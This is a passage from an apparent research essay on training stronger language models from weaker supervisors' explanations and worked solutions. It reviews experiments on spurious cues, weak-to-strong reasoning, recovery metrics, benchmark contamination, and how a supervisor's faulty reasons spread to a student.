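| ComVE: which of two sentences makes sense? | 97.0% | 95.6% | 5.1 | 3.9 |

Explanations reduced the damage on all four tasks, but they also lowered accuracy slightly when there was no cue, by an average of 1.75 points. On ComVE the two effects cancelled out, so the two versions of the student were almost equally accurate with a cue present.

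The annotators didn't know about the cues and never warned against them. For a pair of sentences about children smiling at a camera, the explanation is only that the children must be there to be seen smiling. A student that had learned only to measure length could predict every label in the training set but almost none of that explanation. The explanation therefore penalizes the shortcut, much as paraphrases did in the experiment by Lang and colleagues. An explanation may not need to state the intended rule, as long as the wrong rule doesn't help the student write the explanation.

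The benefit was greatest where the student would otherwise have relied heavily on the cue. The average correlation between the cue and the label-only student's answers was 0.470 in the cases where explanations raised accuracy and 0.128 in those where they lowered it. The researchers also weakened one cue on e-SNLI by adding training examples that went against it. Explanations did better than labels alone only when the correlation between cue and label was above about 0.8. Below that, the labels presumably included enough counterexamples to teach the student that the cue was unreliable. Cues as strong as the planted ones may be rare in ordinary datasets, so the figures in the table are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

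Larger students gained more from explanations. Averaged over all tasks and cues, explanations raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model by 6.85 points and that of the smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters, by 1.78. Without a cue, learning to explain lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 13.2 points. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models write poor explanations and then base their answers on them. The larger models' gains are encouraging for weak-to-strong training, where the student is more capable than its supervisor, although the students here learned from good explanations.

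### Who wrote the explanation, and how good it was

Ludan and colleagues tested how much the content of the explanations mattered by shuffling them among examples with the same label. A true claim about the Liberty Bell, for example, might be paired with an explanation about something else. On CREAK and e-SNLI, with three of the cues, proper explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points over labels alone, and shuffled ones raised it by 2.85. The researchers suspect that having to write any explanation distracts the student from the cue, but they did not test this. If they are right, roughly a quarter of the benefit did not depend on the reasons given. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, however, irrelevant explanations had no effect, so the benefit from shuffled explanations may depend on the student or the task.

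Explanations written by a model worked nearly as well as those written by people. GPT-3 was shown ten human examples, then wrote explanations for the rest of the training set, given the correct label for each item. Training on GPT-3's explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

GPT-3 both wrote these explanations and learned from them, so they can hardly have contained knowledge that the student lacked, apart from what was in the ten human examples. They could still direct the student towards knowledge it already had and away from the cue, which is how elicitation should work. But the supervisor was no weaker than the student, and it was explaining answers known to be correct.

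Related evidence comes from prompting, where a model reads a few explained examples without being trained on them. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on datasets designed to defeat common shortcuts, using prompts with eight correctly labelled examples. Adding human explanations raised average accuracy for two models and lowered it for three. Explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo raised it for all five when GPT-3.5-turbo had first seen a few human explanations, but lowered it for four when it hadn't. So even with correct labels and a capable writer, the way an explanation is written can affect whether it helps. Most of the human raters preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations to those by people, which is in the same direction as the accuracy results.

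### Why other experiments found no gain

e-SNLI was also one of the three real datasets on which Hase and Bansal found no gain. The other two, TACRED and SemEval, require the model to identify the relation between two items in a sentence, such as a person and their spouse. The largest improvement from explanations was 0.63 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Doubling the TACRED training examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without explanations, raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

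A difference between the tests helps reconcile the two sets of results. Hase and Bansal's test questions resembled their training questions, so a shortcut that worked in training would also have worked in the test, and the scores couldn't show which rule the student had learned. When Ludan and colleagues used ordinary e-SNLI data with no planted cue, explanations also failed to help, lowering accuracy by 2.4 points. Explanations improved their results only when the labels fit more than one rule and the test score depended on which one the student had learned.

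Hase and Bansal's artificial task presents a more serious conflict. Each example was a list of 20 numbers, and the student had to decide, for instance, whether 80 occurred more often than 40. A code at the start of the list determined which pair of numbers to compare. The explanation gave the right pair along with a decoy pair, and the code showed which was which. When the two pairs varied independently, the student did better with 5,000 explained examples than with 50,000 unexplained ones, where it reached 87%.

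The researchers then arranged the training data so that the decoy pair always gave the same answer as the right pair. This is the ambiguity Lampinen and colleagues studied, but here explanations didn't resolve it. In a test where the two pairs could give different answers, accuracy was around 75%, about what the student would get by answering yes whenever either pair gave yes. Removing the decoy pair from the explanations didn't help.

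Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model reads an explanation as a person would. A person would take the extra numbers as an instruction about what to count, but the student saw only a few more numbers at the end of the list and could not learn their meaning from the confounded training data. The agents in the colour-and-shape experiment had an advantage because they had to produce the explanations themselves and could learn what each word meant from the objects in front of them. The Bayesian example assumes that the student knows what the supervisor's reason means, and if it doesn't, the reason leaves its beliefs unchanged.

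From their experiments, Hase and Bansal drew up six conditions for their method of retrieving explanations written for earlier examples:

1. The question and the explanation together make it easier to infer something relevant than the question does alone.
2. Some easily computed feature links a new question to the explanations that bear on it.
3. Explanations written for some examples are useful for others.
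4. The model knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn to.
5. The model that answers the questions is good enough before the retrieval system starts to train.
6. The retrieval system is good enough before the model that answers the questions starts to train.

They concluded that at least one of these requirements was not met on the three real datasets, but they couldn't tell which. The requirements about retrieval don't apply when explanations serve as training targets. But the student still has to understand the explanations, and they have to contain information that it would not easily have inferred without them.

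Hase and Bansal pointed out in 2021 that progress in AI affects these two requirements in opposite ways, because models need explanations less as they know more, but can get more out of them as their understanding of language improves.

### How many examples the reasoning steps save

A worked solution can separate rival rules as well, because rules that give the same answer may reach it by different steps. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measured how much this helps. They compare the true rule with a rival as follows:

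I = −log(share of inputs on which the two rules give the same steps and the same answer)

To find the value for a whole task, they consider every rival whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, and take the one with the lowest I, which is the hardest to rule out. If there are N candidate rules and the student may fail with probability δ, the number of worked solutions that is enough to bring the student's error down to ε is

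(log N + log(1/δ)) / I

The corresponding bound for answers alone has ε in place of I. Since I is never smaller than ε, correct steps can't increase the number of examples needed in this setting.

Suppose the rule "the screen looks right" gives the wrong verdict on 1% of programs. A student trained on correct verdicts alone needs about 300 programs to have a 95% chance of seeing one that exposes the faulty rule. If the reasoning behind the faulty rule differs from the reasoning behind the intended rule on half of all programs, five worked solutions give the student about a 97% chance of seeing the difference. Explanations can therefore rule out the faulty rule before the student sees a program on which it fails, which is useful because rare failures are the ones a supervisor would most like to prevent.

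Steps help more when they are more closely tied to the rule. Steps that vary independently of the answer add nothing, but if a step states the whole rule, one example is enough. In a simulation with small machines that move from state to state as they read a string of ten symbols, the theory predicted that revealing the states would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and the measured factor was between 100 and 1,000. The early states supplied most of the information, so showing the later ones helped less and less. In another simulation, with a simple rule that generated one symbol after another, the predicted reduction was a factor of 6 and the measured one was about 5.

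Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later studied how the length of a solution affects the number of examples a student needs. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, they considered a single rule that produces each next symbol from everything before it. They proved that, for any class of rules that can be learned from single steps, a student that sees every step needs a number of examples that stays below a fixed bound, however long the solutions are. A student that sees only final answers may need a number that grows in proportion to the length of the solution, although for some classes of rules it grows more slowly or not at all.

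A language model generates its steps partly at random, so a full solution is only one sample of how the reasoning could have gone. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extended the theory to this case. In one class of rules, each new symbol depends on the previous d symbols. When solutions are d² steps long, the student needs about d/ε examples if it is trained on full solutions and about d²/ε if it is trained only on final answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100, full solutions therefore reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 100. An efficient algorithm can also learn these rules from full solutions, but none can learn them from final answers alone if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

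In all of these results, the steps come from the true rule. Altabaa and colleagues also considered the case where no rule available to the student can reproduce the steps it sees. Training on the steps can then be worse than ignoring them. In their extreme example, one of the student's rules gets every answer right, but all of its rules fail equally badly at reproducing the steps. A student that tries to match the steps has no reason to prefer the rule with the right answers, which it would have found from the answers alone. More generally, steps are a poor guide whenever a rule that gives bad answers matches them as well as any other rule does, as when a manager gives superficial reasons for sound approvals.

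Correct steps can also make a student's reasoning worse if there are too few of them. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) trained a simple model to imitate the steps by which a standard algorithm fits a formula to data, then ran it for more steps than it had seen in training. When each problem came with little data, adding more teacher steps at first made the model's long reasoning worse, then made it stable. A partly learned procedure can magnify its own errors each time the model repeats it. The same pattern appeared in more realistic versions of the model, though all were far simpler than a language model.

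### When the labels are wrong as well

All of this evidence concerns ambiguity rather than a supervisor's mistakes. The labels or rewards in the experiments were correct, apart from any ordinary annotation errors, and the explanations came from people, from a simulated environment with access to the truth, or from models that could see the right answer. The theoretical results mostly assume correct steps, and even where Altabaa and colleagues drop that assumption, they measure the student's error against the supplied labels.

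Suppose, in the Bayesian example, that the student expects 95% of labels to follow the true rule, and the manager then wrongly approves the program that leaks customer records. This label is 19 times as likely under the rule about the screen as under the intended rule, so it cuts the student's belief in the intended rule from 0.30 to about 0.02. One reason that names the intended rule would raise that belief only to 0.08, and raising it above one half would take three such reasons with independent errors.

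The manager is more likely to write that everything displays correctly. If the student treats that reason as new evidence, its belief in the intended rule falls below 0.01.

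## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's worked solutions

The experiments so far mostly gave students sound explanations of correct labels. Mathematics problems allow a more realistic test, because a small model can write full solutions, mistakes included, and a larger model can train on them. The larger model learns to write the reasoning before the answer.

Two studies of this procedure seem to conflict. In one, a student that imitated a weak model's solutions did worse on competition problems than the weak model itself. In the other, imitating the weak model's solutions raised the student's average score by about half, and imitation worked nearly as well when every solution ended in a wrong answer.

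### Imitating every solution

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used Llama2-70b, which has 70 billion parameters, as the student. The smallest of its three supervisors, Gemma-2b, has about 2 billion. As in the 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, each supervisor was trained on correct solutions to half of the problems and then wrote its own solutions to the other half. The problems came from two standard datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

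On MATH, Gemma answered 11.6% of the test questions correctly. After training on all of Gemma's solutions, the student answered 10.0%, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was −26%. Only 644 of Gemma's 6,000 solutions had reached the right answer. A student trained on those 644 alone scored 15.6%, so adding the other 5,356 lowered its accuracy, but identifying the correct solutions requires knowing the answers. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reused Yang and colleagues' weak solutions and presents a theory that predicts this kind of loss, in which plain imitation teaches the student the intended concept but reduces its accuracy.

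On GSM8K, Gemma scored 25.2% and the student that imitated it scored 29.0%. This looks like a small success until one sees what the student could do in other ways:

| What Llama2-70b did | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answered with no examples | 18.4% |
| Read four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt, without training | 56.5% |
| Trained on all of Gemma's solutions | 29.0% |
| Trained on Gemma's solutions whose answers matched its own | 42.9% |
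| Trained on Gemma's correct solutions | 46.4% |
| Trained on all of its own solutions, written after reading four of Gemma's | 58.6% |
| Trained on its own solutions whose answers matched Gemma's | 59.2% |
| Trained on ground-truth solutions | about 72% |

Reading four of Gemma's solutions, chosen at random and never checked, tripled the student's score. Training on all 7,000 raised it by only about half as much. The four examples presumably showed the student what kind of answer to write without changing how it reasoned, whereas training taught it to reason like Gemma. Even training on only Gemma's correct solutions left the student 10 points below its score from reading four examples.

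Training on the student's own solutions gave a score 16 points higher than training on Gemma's, and the quality of the reasoning doesn't explain the difference. When GPT-4o checked the solutions on which the two models agreed, it found no faulty step in 73% of Gemma's and 74% of the student's. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would write itself. If so, a stronger model would learn less easily from a weak supervisor's explanations than from its own, even when the supervisor's are right.

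### Keeping agreements, then learning from mistakes

Yang and colleagues designed a two-stage method that needs no correct answers for the student's training questions. The first stage works as follows.

1. The supervisor writes a solution to each question.
2. The student reads four of the supervisor's solutions and then writes its own solution to each question.
3. The researchers keep only the questions on which the two final answers match.
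4. They train copies of the student on the supervisor's matching solutions, on the student's own, and on both.
5. The newly trained models write fresh solutions, and the process repeats.

In one question, Bob has 10 roommates, John has five more than twice as many, and the task is to find how many John has. The supervisor overlooked the word "twice" and wrote 10 + 5 = 15. If the student correctly writes 2 × 10 + 5 = 25, the answers differ and the first stage drops the question. Two models can reach the same wrong answer, but on an open-ended problem they are more likely to agree on the right one. With Gemma as supervisor, 88% of the answers kept from GSM8K were correct.

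After two rounds, the student trained on both kinds of solution scored 56.0%, up from 29.0% with plain imitation but no better than the 56.5% it got from reading four examples. The version trained only on its own solutions scored higher, at 60.1%, but its answers varied less. In ten attempts at each question, it answered 80% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 85% for the version trained on both kinds. The researchers used the version with more varied answers in the second stage.

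The second stage brings back the supervisor's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. The student answers each question ten times, and if at least six answers agree, the researchers treat the common answer as correct. In the roommates example, a solution ending in 25 becomes the preferred one and the supervisor's "10 + 5 = 15" the rejected one. Where the supervisor agrees with the student's common answer, the supervisor's solution is preferred and one of the student's stray answers is rejected. One of the losses they used, called DPO, is

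−log σ(β [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

P is the student's current probability of writing a solution, and P₀ is its probability before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls as the student shifts probability from the rejected solution to the preferred one, so the student learns not to overlook "twice", whereas imitation would have taught it that mistake.

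The second stage raised the GSM8K score to 64.5%. The supervisor's solutions helped at this stage. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, pairs that included its solutions raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%, while pairs made entirely from the student's own answers gave 62.4%. Putting four carefully selected Gemma solutions in the prompt did almost as well as the full method, reaching 64.1% without any training. But selecting good examples without knowing the correct answers is difficult, and the researchers left that problem open.

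The method depends on the student being right when it is confident, but its confident answers on MATH were often wrong. DPO lowered the MATH score with all three supervisors. A related loss called ORPO raised it by 1 to 2 points, to 16.0% with Gemma.

In a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues used Llama3-8b-instruct to supervise Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a set of very hard questions from several disciplines. The supervisor had no extra training on the task and scored 11.8%. A student that imitated all its solutions scored 12.5%, and a student trained with the two-stage method scored 15.7%. The test had 313 questions, so the second student answered about ten more correctly than the first.

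### A student that gained from wrong solutions

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) got much better results from plain imitation. Their students and supervisors were all Qwen2.5 models. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had trained the supervisors in *SimpleRL-Zoo* by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This training made the small models' solutions longer and more structured. The 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) model, for example, became much more likely to break a problem into smaller goals.

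The 1.5B supervisor wrote one solution to each training question, and the researchers trained the student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to reproduce these solutions. They also trained one copy of the student on only the solutions with correct final answers and another on only those with incorrect final answers. They tested all the trained models on four sets of mathematics and science problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

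| | MATH | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AMC | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B supervisor | 59.0 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| Untrained student | 60.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 30.7 |
| Student, all solutions | 71.2 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 31.8 | 45.6 |
| Student, correct only | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.7 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 50.8 |
| Student, incorrect only | 70.2 | 32.4 | 37.9 | 42.5 | 35.9 | 43.8 |

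The student trained only on incorrect solutions averaged 43.8, below the 45.6 of the student trained on all solutions, although Yuan and colleagues write that it did better. The gap is too small to matter much, since the incorrect-only student would be slightly ahead without AMC, which has only 40 questions. For a 14B student with a 7B supervisor, training on incorrect solutions did marginally better than training on all of them (50.3 against 50.0). For a 32B student with a 14B supervisor, it did worse (55.9 against 58.7). In all three cases, training on incorrect solutions raised the student far above its untrained score.

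Filtering by answer also confounds the comparison, because it changes the questions as well as the solutions. A supervisor fails more often on hard questions, so the incorrect set probably contains more of them, and the student may benefit from training on harder problems.

A solution with a wrong final answer can contain mostly sound reasoning or none at all. In one example from the paper, the task was to count certain chains of nested sets and give the last digit of the total. The supervisor correctly worked out that the total was 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, but then wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0, when it ends in 5. That single slip made its final answer wrong. The untrained student had set up the problem wrongly. After training on the supervisor's solutions to other questions, the student followed the supervisor's approach and did the arithmetic correctly. By contrast, the "10 + 5" solution to the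 roommates problem contains nothing worth learning, because its only step is the mistake.

Yuan and colleagues also compared small supervisors that had gone through the reinforcement learning with larger ones that hadn't. On AMC, the 32B model without it scored 42.5% and the 1.5B model with it scored 27.5%. But the 1.5B model was the better supervisor. The 7B student scored 52.5% on AMC after learning from the 1.5B model and 40.0% after learning from the 32B model. On MATH, the student scored 71.2% and 67.2% respectively. Among supervisors without the reinforcement learning, increasing the size from 1.5B to as much as 32B made no meaningful difference to the student.

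So a supervisor's test score is a poor guide to the value of its solutions, much as Li and Cai found for labels. But the reinforcement learning made the supervisors' solutions longer, changed their structure and made more of them correct, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

### How a recovery score can hide harm

Yuan and colleagues summarise their results with a metric called the reasoning gap recovered. It differs from the PGR only in its ceiling, which is the student's score after its own reinforcement learning.

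They also tried a supervisor with only 0.5 billion parameters, which scored 32.2% on MATH. The 7B student had scored 60.2% before training. After imitating all of the small model's solutions it scored 52.0%, so the training had made it clearly worse. The ceiling was 80.2%, and the reported recovery was

(52.0 − 32.2) / (80.2 − 32.2) = 19.8 / 48.0 ≈ 41%

The score is positive because it starts from the supervisor, and the student began nearly 30 points above the supervisor. Measured from the untrained student instead, the result is

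(52.0 − 60.2) / (80.2 − 60.2) = −8.2 / 20.0 = −41%

The same student also fell from 25.6% to 16.3% on OlympiadBench and from 40% to 35% on AMC, where the reported recoveries were 20% and 36%. It improved on Minerva. When the researchers kept only the 0.5B model's correct solutions, the student's MATH score rose to 69.2%, so the incorrect solutions caused the damage.

PGR can also mislead in the other direction. Llama2-70b's PGR on MATH was −26% with Gemma as supervisor, but it had scored only 7.2% before training, so imitation helped it by that measure. On GSM8K its PGR was +8%, but it scored far lower after imitation than it had when shown four examples without training. The untrained baseline therefore needs to be the student's best score without training, since prompting it with only the question can badly understate its ability.

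### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less when the baselines match. Gemma got about nine in ten MATH problems wrong, and a student that imitated it did worse than one trained only on its correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues' 0.5B model got about two in three wrong, and imitating it also harmed their student. Their good results came from supervisors of 1.5B and larger. The 1.5B model scored nearly as high on MATH as the 7B student did before training, and it also raised a 14B student from 62.2% to 70.2%.

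Some of the larger supervisors were hardly weak. The 7B supervisor averaged 50.5% across the five tests, while the 14B student averaged 35.9% before training and did no better than its supervisor afterward. Models have long learned by imitating others that are better at a task. The 1.5B supervisor provides stronger evidence of weak-to-strong training because it started slightly behind both the 7B and the 14B student on MATH.

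However, the supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine the result by itself. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a 7B DeepSeek supervisor that scored 11.4% on MATH, almost the same as Gemma. A 67B student trained to imitate all its solutions, without filtering, reached 16.8%, well above the supervisor's score, compared with a ceiling of 19.6%. But the paper doesn't report the student's score before training, so it isn't clear how much the student improved by training on the solutions.

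**Long solutions.** The student may also improve because long solutions contain more useful steps and demonstrate a way of working that short ones don't. The 7B student's average response on AMC grew from 883 to 1,546 tokens after it learned from the 1.5B supervisor. But long solutions are not always enough. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that solutions from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, a model built for extended reasoning, could be ineffective for the stronger Qwen-3-14B. It found no simple rule, based on size or model family, for predicting which supervisor suits which student. Long solutions are also not always necessary, since the DeepSeek student outperformed its supervisor after learning from ordinary step-by-step answers.

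The Qwen students may also have needed very little teaching. Zeng and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 models see a lot of synthetic data in pretraining and can already follow instructions and check their own work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same model gained 11 points from the 1.5B supervisor's solutions. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so gains on this benchmark are weak evidence that a model has learned anything from its supervision. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little from random rewards or got worse.

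Part of the reason may be that the model's training data included the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH test question, and it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, but random rewards did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math developers' report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH. *Checking the Checkers* lists contamination as one of three competing explanations for the random-reward results and treats the question as open.

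Memorised questions can't account for all of the gains in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, because the 7B student improved by 24 points on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of memorisation. But the student's Minerva score before training may have been artificially low. Wu and colleagues also found that wrapping questions in a chat format sharply reduced the scores of untrained Qwen models, and that much of the apparent benefit of later training came from getting used to the format. The untrained student's GPQA score may also have been artificially low. It was 14.1%, while guessing among the four options should score about 25%, so the student was probably failing to give answers in the expected form. Minerva and GPQA together account for more than half of the average gain from the 1.5B supervisor.

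A student trained on its own solutions would help separate these effects, because it would learn the format without learning anything from the supervisor. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training a student this way worked far better than training it to imitate Gemma. The Qwen comparison doesn't include this control.

**Supervisors trained on verified answers.** The Qwen supervisors also had the advantage of reinforcement learning on questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The students later learned from solutions to MATH training questions, and the supervisors had probably already earned rewards for getting many of those right. Zeng and colleagues report that this training raised the 1.5B model's MATH test score from 29.6% to 59.0%. Yang and colleagues' supervisors had seen correct solutions too, but to a different half of the problems. These advantages would be hard to reproduce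 outside an experiment, because a person supervising a model on problems that nobody can check would have no verified answers to practise on.

I think the supervisor's advantage and the students' pretraining are more convincing explanations than solution length alone, because each would help with both correct and incorrect solutions. But no experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the DeepSeek result shows that plain imitation can work with an inaccurate supervisor and a student from another family.

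### Training the weak model to help

If solving problems and teaching are different skills, a developer could train the weak model to be useful to another model. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Allspark* without training the stronger model. Two copies of a small model take turns writing parts of the same chain of reasoning, and one of them, which stays fixed, gives the final answer. The other learns by reinforcement learning and is rewarded when that answer is correct. The researchers then replace the fixed copy with a stronger model, which continues the trained copy's reasoning and gives the answer.

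They tested a 1.7B Qwen3 helper with a 4B student on 128 mathematics questions and 128 logical reasoning questions:

| Helper | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Trained to help | 96.1% | 82.8% |

Training the small model to solve problems alone raised its own mathematics score from 81.3% to 89.8% but made it a worse helper for the 4B student in mathematics. Training it to help avoided most of this harm but barely helped the student. With the best helper, the 4B model's score changed by one question in mathematics and two in logical reasoning, and one of these changes was a gain and the other a loss. The researchers had also used these questions to choose which version of the helper to keep.

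Larger models gained more. On 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, a 276-billion-parameter helper raised the best score of a 975-billion-parameter model from 78.1% to 81.6%. The same helper also improved two models from other developers, raising Kimi-K2.6's score by 11.5 points and Nemotron-3-Ultra's by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on how long Nemotron was allowed to think. Some of these gains may come from the procedure, because the system ended the reasoning at a limit and asked for an answer when a model had a helper, whereas a model working alone had to stop and answer unprompted.

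In this design the student receives a weak model's reasoning as input, so it can ignore a bad step without lasting effect on its parameters. The training reward still depends on correct answers, as it did for the Qwen supervisors.

Liang and colleagues also describe 2026 methods that train the student on what the weak model has learned and not on the text it writes. One of them, Direct-OPD, compares the weak model before and after reinforcement learning. The student writes its own solution, and its reward depends on

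log P(after training) − log P(before training)

where P is the probability the weak model gives to the student's text. If training made the weak model more likely to write a certain step, the student earns a reward for writing it. A habit that the weak model had just as strongly before training contributes nothing, so many of its old weaknesses should cancel out. The student never has to imitate a weak solution.

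### The same answers with and without the reasoning

None of these experiments shows whether the supervisor's reasoning helped more than its answers alone. Shi and colleagues came closest when they trained a student on a supervisor's step-by-step solutions to GSM8K, then repeated the experiment with direct answers. The paper reports that the comparison used DeepSeek models, but the step-by-step figures match its results for an 8B Llama 3 supervisor and a 70B Llama 3 student.

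| Form of supervision | Supervisor | Trained student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step solutions | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7.2% |
| Direct answers | 14.6% | 13.6% | 30.9% | −5.9% |

Without reasoning, the supervisor's own accuracy fell by 60 points, so the student trained without reasoning had mostly incorrect supervision, while the student trained with it had mostly correct supervision. Because of this difference, the figures don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning is critical, which they explain by saying that it lets the student check each step and learn how to break a problem down.

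Training on direct answers also lowered the ceiling. Even with ground truth, a student trained on direct answers scored 49 points lower than one trained on solutions, presumably because it had to answer without working anything out. Most of the difference between the two weakly supervised students would therefore exist even with a perfect supervisor. The PGR accounts for the different ceilings, but both values are close to zero. On 1,319 test questions, the student trained on solutions got about five more right than its supervisor, and the one trained on direct answers got about thirteen fewer right than its own. The paper also gives results for MATH, but its direct-answer figures for the supervisor and the ceiling are identical to those for GSM8K, so they are probably a mistake.

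No published study appears to have trained the same student on a weak supervisor's answers both with and without the supervisor's reasoning. In such a study, the supervisor would solve every problem step by step. One copy of the student would train on the full solutions and another on only the final answers, so both would receive the same wrong answers. Both copies would also need to be free to reason at test time. Otherwise the experiment would mainly measure the benefit of writing out the steps.

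Outside weak-to-strong training, *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) reports a comparison that favoured labels. A 3B model trained on 8,000 bare labels scored 0.868 on the main test, while the best model trained on a mixture of rationales and labels scored 0.767. A model trained on 778 rationales alone scored 0.375. But the label-only model had more than three times as many labels as the mixed one, so the comparison isn't matched.

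Reinforcement learning is a fairer way to use bare answers, because the student writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its final answer matches the supervisor's. *SwS* (2025) reports that a student trained this way kept improving on problems labelled by a generally weaker model. Its method first removed problems on which the student and supervisor consistently disagreed. This resembles the first stage of Yang and colleagues' method, except that the student never sees the supervisor's reasoning.

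Training on bare answers used this way can work even when many of them are wrong, at least for some students. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the wrong answer the student itself gave most often. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama's results got worse once half were wrong, and it learned to match the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. A matched comparison of answers and explanations would therefore need students from more than one family, since a Qwen student might do well with either.

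## How a supervisor's errors pass through its explanations

Suppose a reviewer who thinks longer answers are better compares pairs of chatbot answers and always picks the longer one. The longer answer is better in 80% of the pairs, so 80% of her labels are correct. One student trains on her labels alone. Another also learns to write her reasons, such as "the second answer is better because it is longer". Without a direct comparison of two such students, we can only judge which one picks up more of her mistake from theory and from experiments that each test part of the process.

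### One bit against a hundred words

A label that only marks which of two answers is better carries at most one bit of information, so ten thousand labels carry at most 10,000 bits, about the size of a plain text file of 1,250 characters. Ten thousand explanations of a hundred words each contain a million words.

When the supervisor's explanations are training targets, the student learns to predict every token in them. If the student typically gives the actual next token a probability of one in four, each token carries two bits of information, and a hundred-word explanation of about 130 tokens carries about 260 bits. The explanation also dominates the training loss, because the label is only one of about 131 terms in the sum unless the developer gives it extra weight.

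The reviewer's reasons can therefore carry far more information about a mistake than her labels can. But most of the 260 bits concern wording, and a sound reason takes as many bits as a faulty one. The one-bit limit also applies only to yes-or-no labels, because a soft label such as "70% yes" can carry more. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied how a teacher model's liking for a particular animal passes to a student. The liking passed more consistently, and with less training, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token than when it learned from text the teacher had written.

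### What the student learns from the reviewer

Suppose both students start by assigning a 99% probability to the rule that the reviewer rewards quality and 1% to the rule that she rewards length. Both also assume that she follows her rule 80% of the time. When the longer answer is also the better one, her label is equally likely under either rule, so the probabilities stay the same. When the shorter answer is better and she picks the longer one, her label is four times as likely under the length rule. After three such labels, the quality rule is still more probable, but a fourth raises the probability of the length rule to 72%. If one pair in five produces such a label, reaching that point takes about 20 pairs.

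When the reviewer gives reasons, every pair is evidence about which rule she uses. If the student expects her to name the rule she actually uses 80% of the time and the other rule 20% of the time, each "because it is longer" also counts four to one in favor of the length rule, and the student favors that rule after at most four pairs. There is a 41% chance that the longer answer was the better one in all four. In that case the student has adopted the reviewer's mistaken rule without seeing a wrong label.

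In the theory of Altabaa and colleagues, correct reasoning steps could expose a faulty rule before the student saw it fail. Here, a faulty reason teaches the faulty rule just as early. Checking the labels and removing every pair that the reviewer got wrong doesn't solve the problem. The student trained on labels alone stays 99% sure that she rewards quality, but the reviewer still gives length as her reason for every remaining choice.

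After a few hundred unfiltered pairs, the students would differ little, because both would have settled on the length rule. Her reasons do the most harm when labels alone would have left the student undecided, as in a short training run. The student also changes this quickly only if it treats each reason as new evidence, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning. An ideal student would count all the reasons that come from one belief as a single piece of evidence, which would raise the length rule only to about 4%.

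A student that has learned the reviewer's rule disagrees with her less, so its misfit is smaller. A smaller misfit weakens the guarantee of Charikar and colleagues, under which the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Their theory doesn't cover training on explanations, so applying it here is an inference. The student with the smaller misfit could still be the more accurate one, because the ranges of possible error overlap. If the supervisor's error is 0.20, the student's error is between 0.03 and 0.12 when the misfit is 0.08, and between 0.09 and 0.18 when the misfit is 0.02.

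### Whether a capable model rejects a visible mistake

Explanations can also make a supervisor's errors easier to catch. Anyone who reads "because it is longer" can tell that the reviewer is judging by length, which a single label would not reveal. A person or another model could remove the reason before training, and a capable student might recognise that it is a poor one. *Trace-of-Thought Prompting* (McDonald and Emami, 2025) makes a similar case for having one model plan the steps of a solution and another carry them out, since someone can correct a bad plan before the second model uses it.

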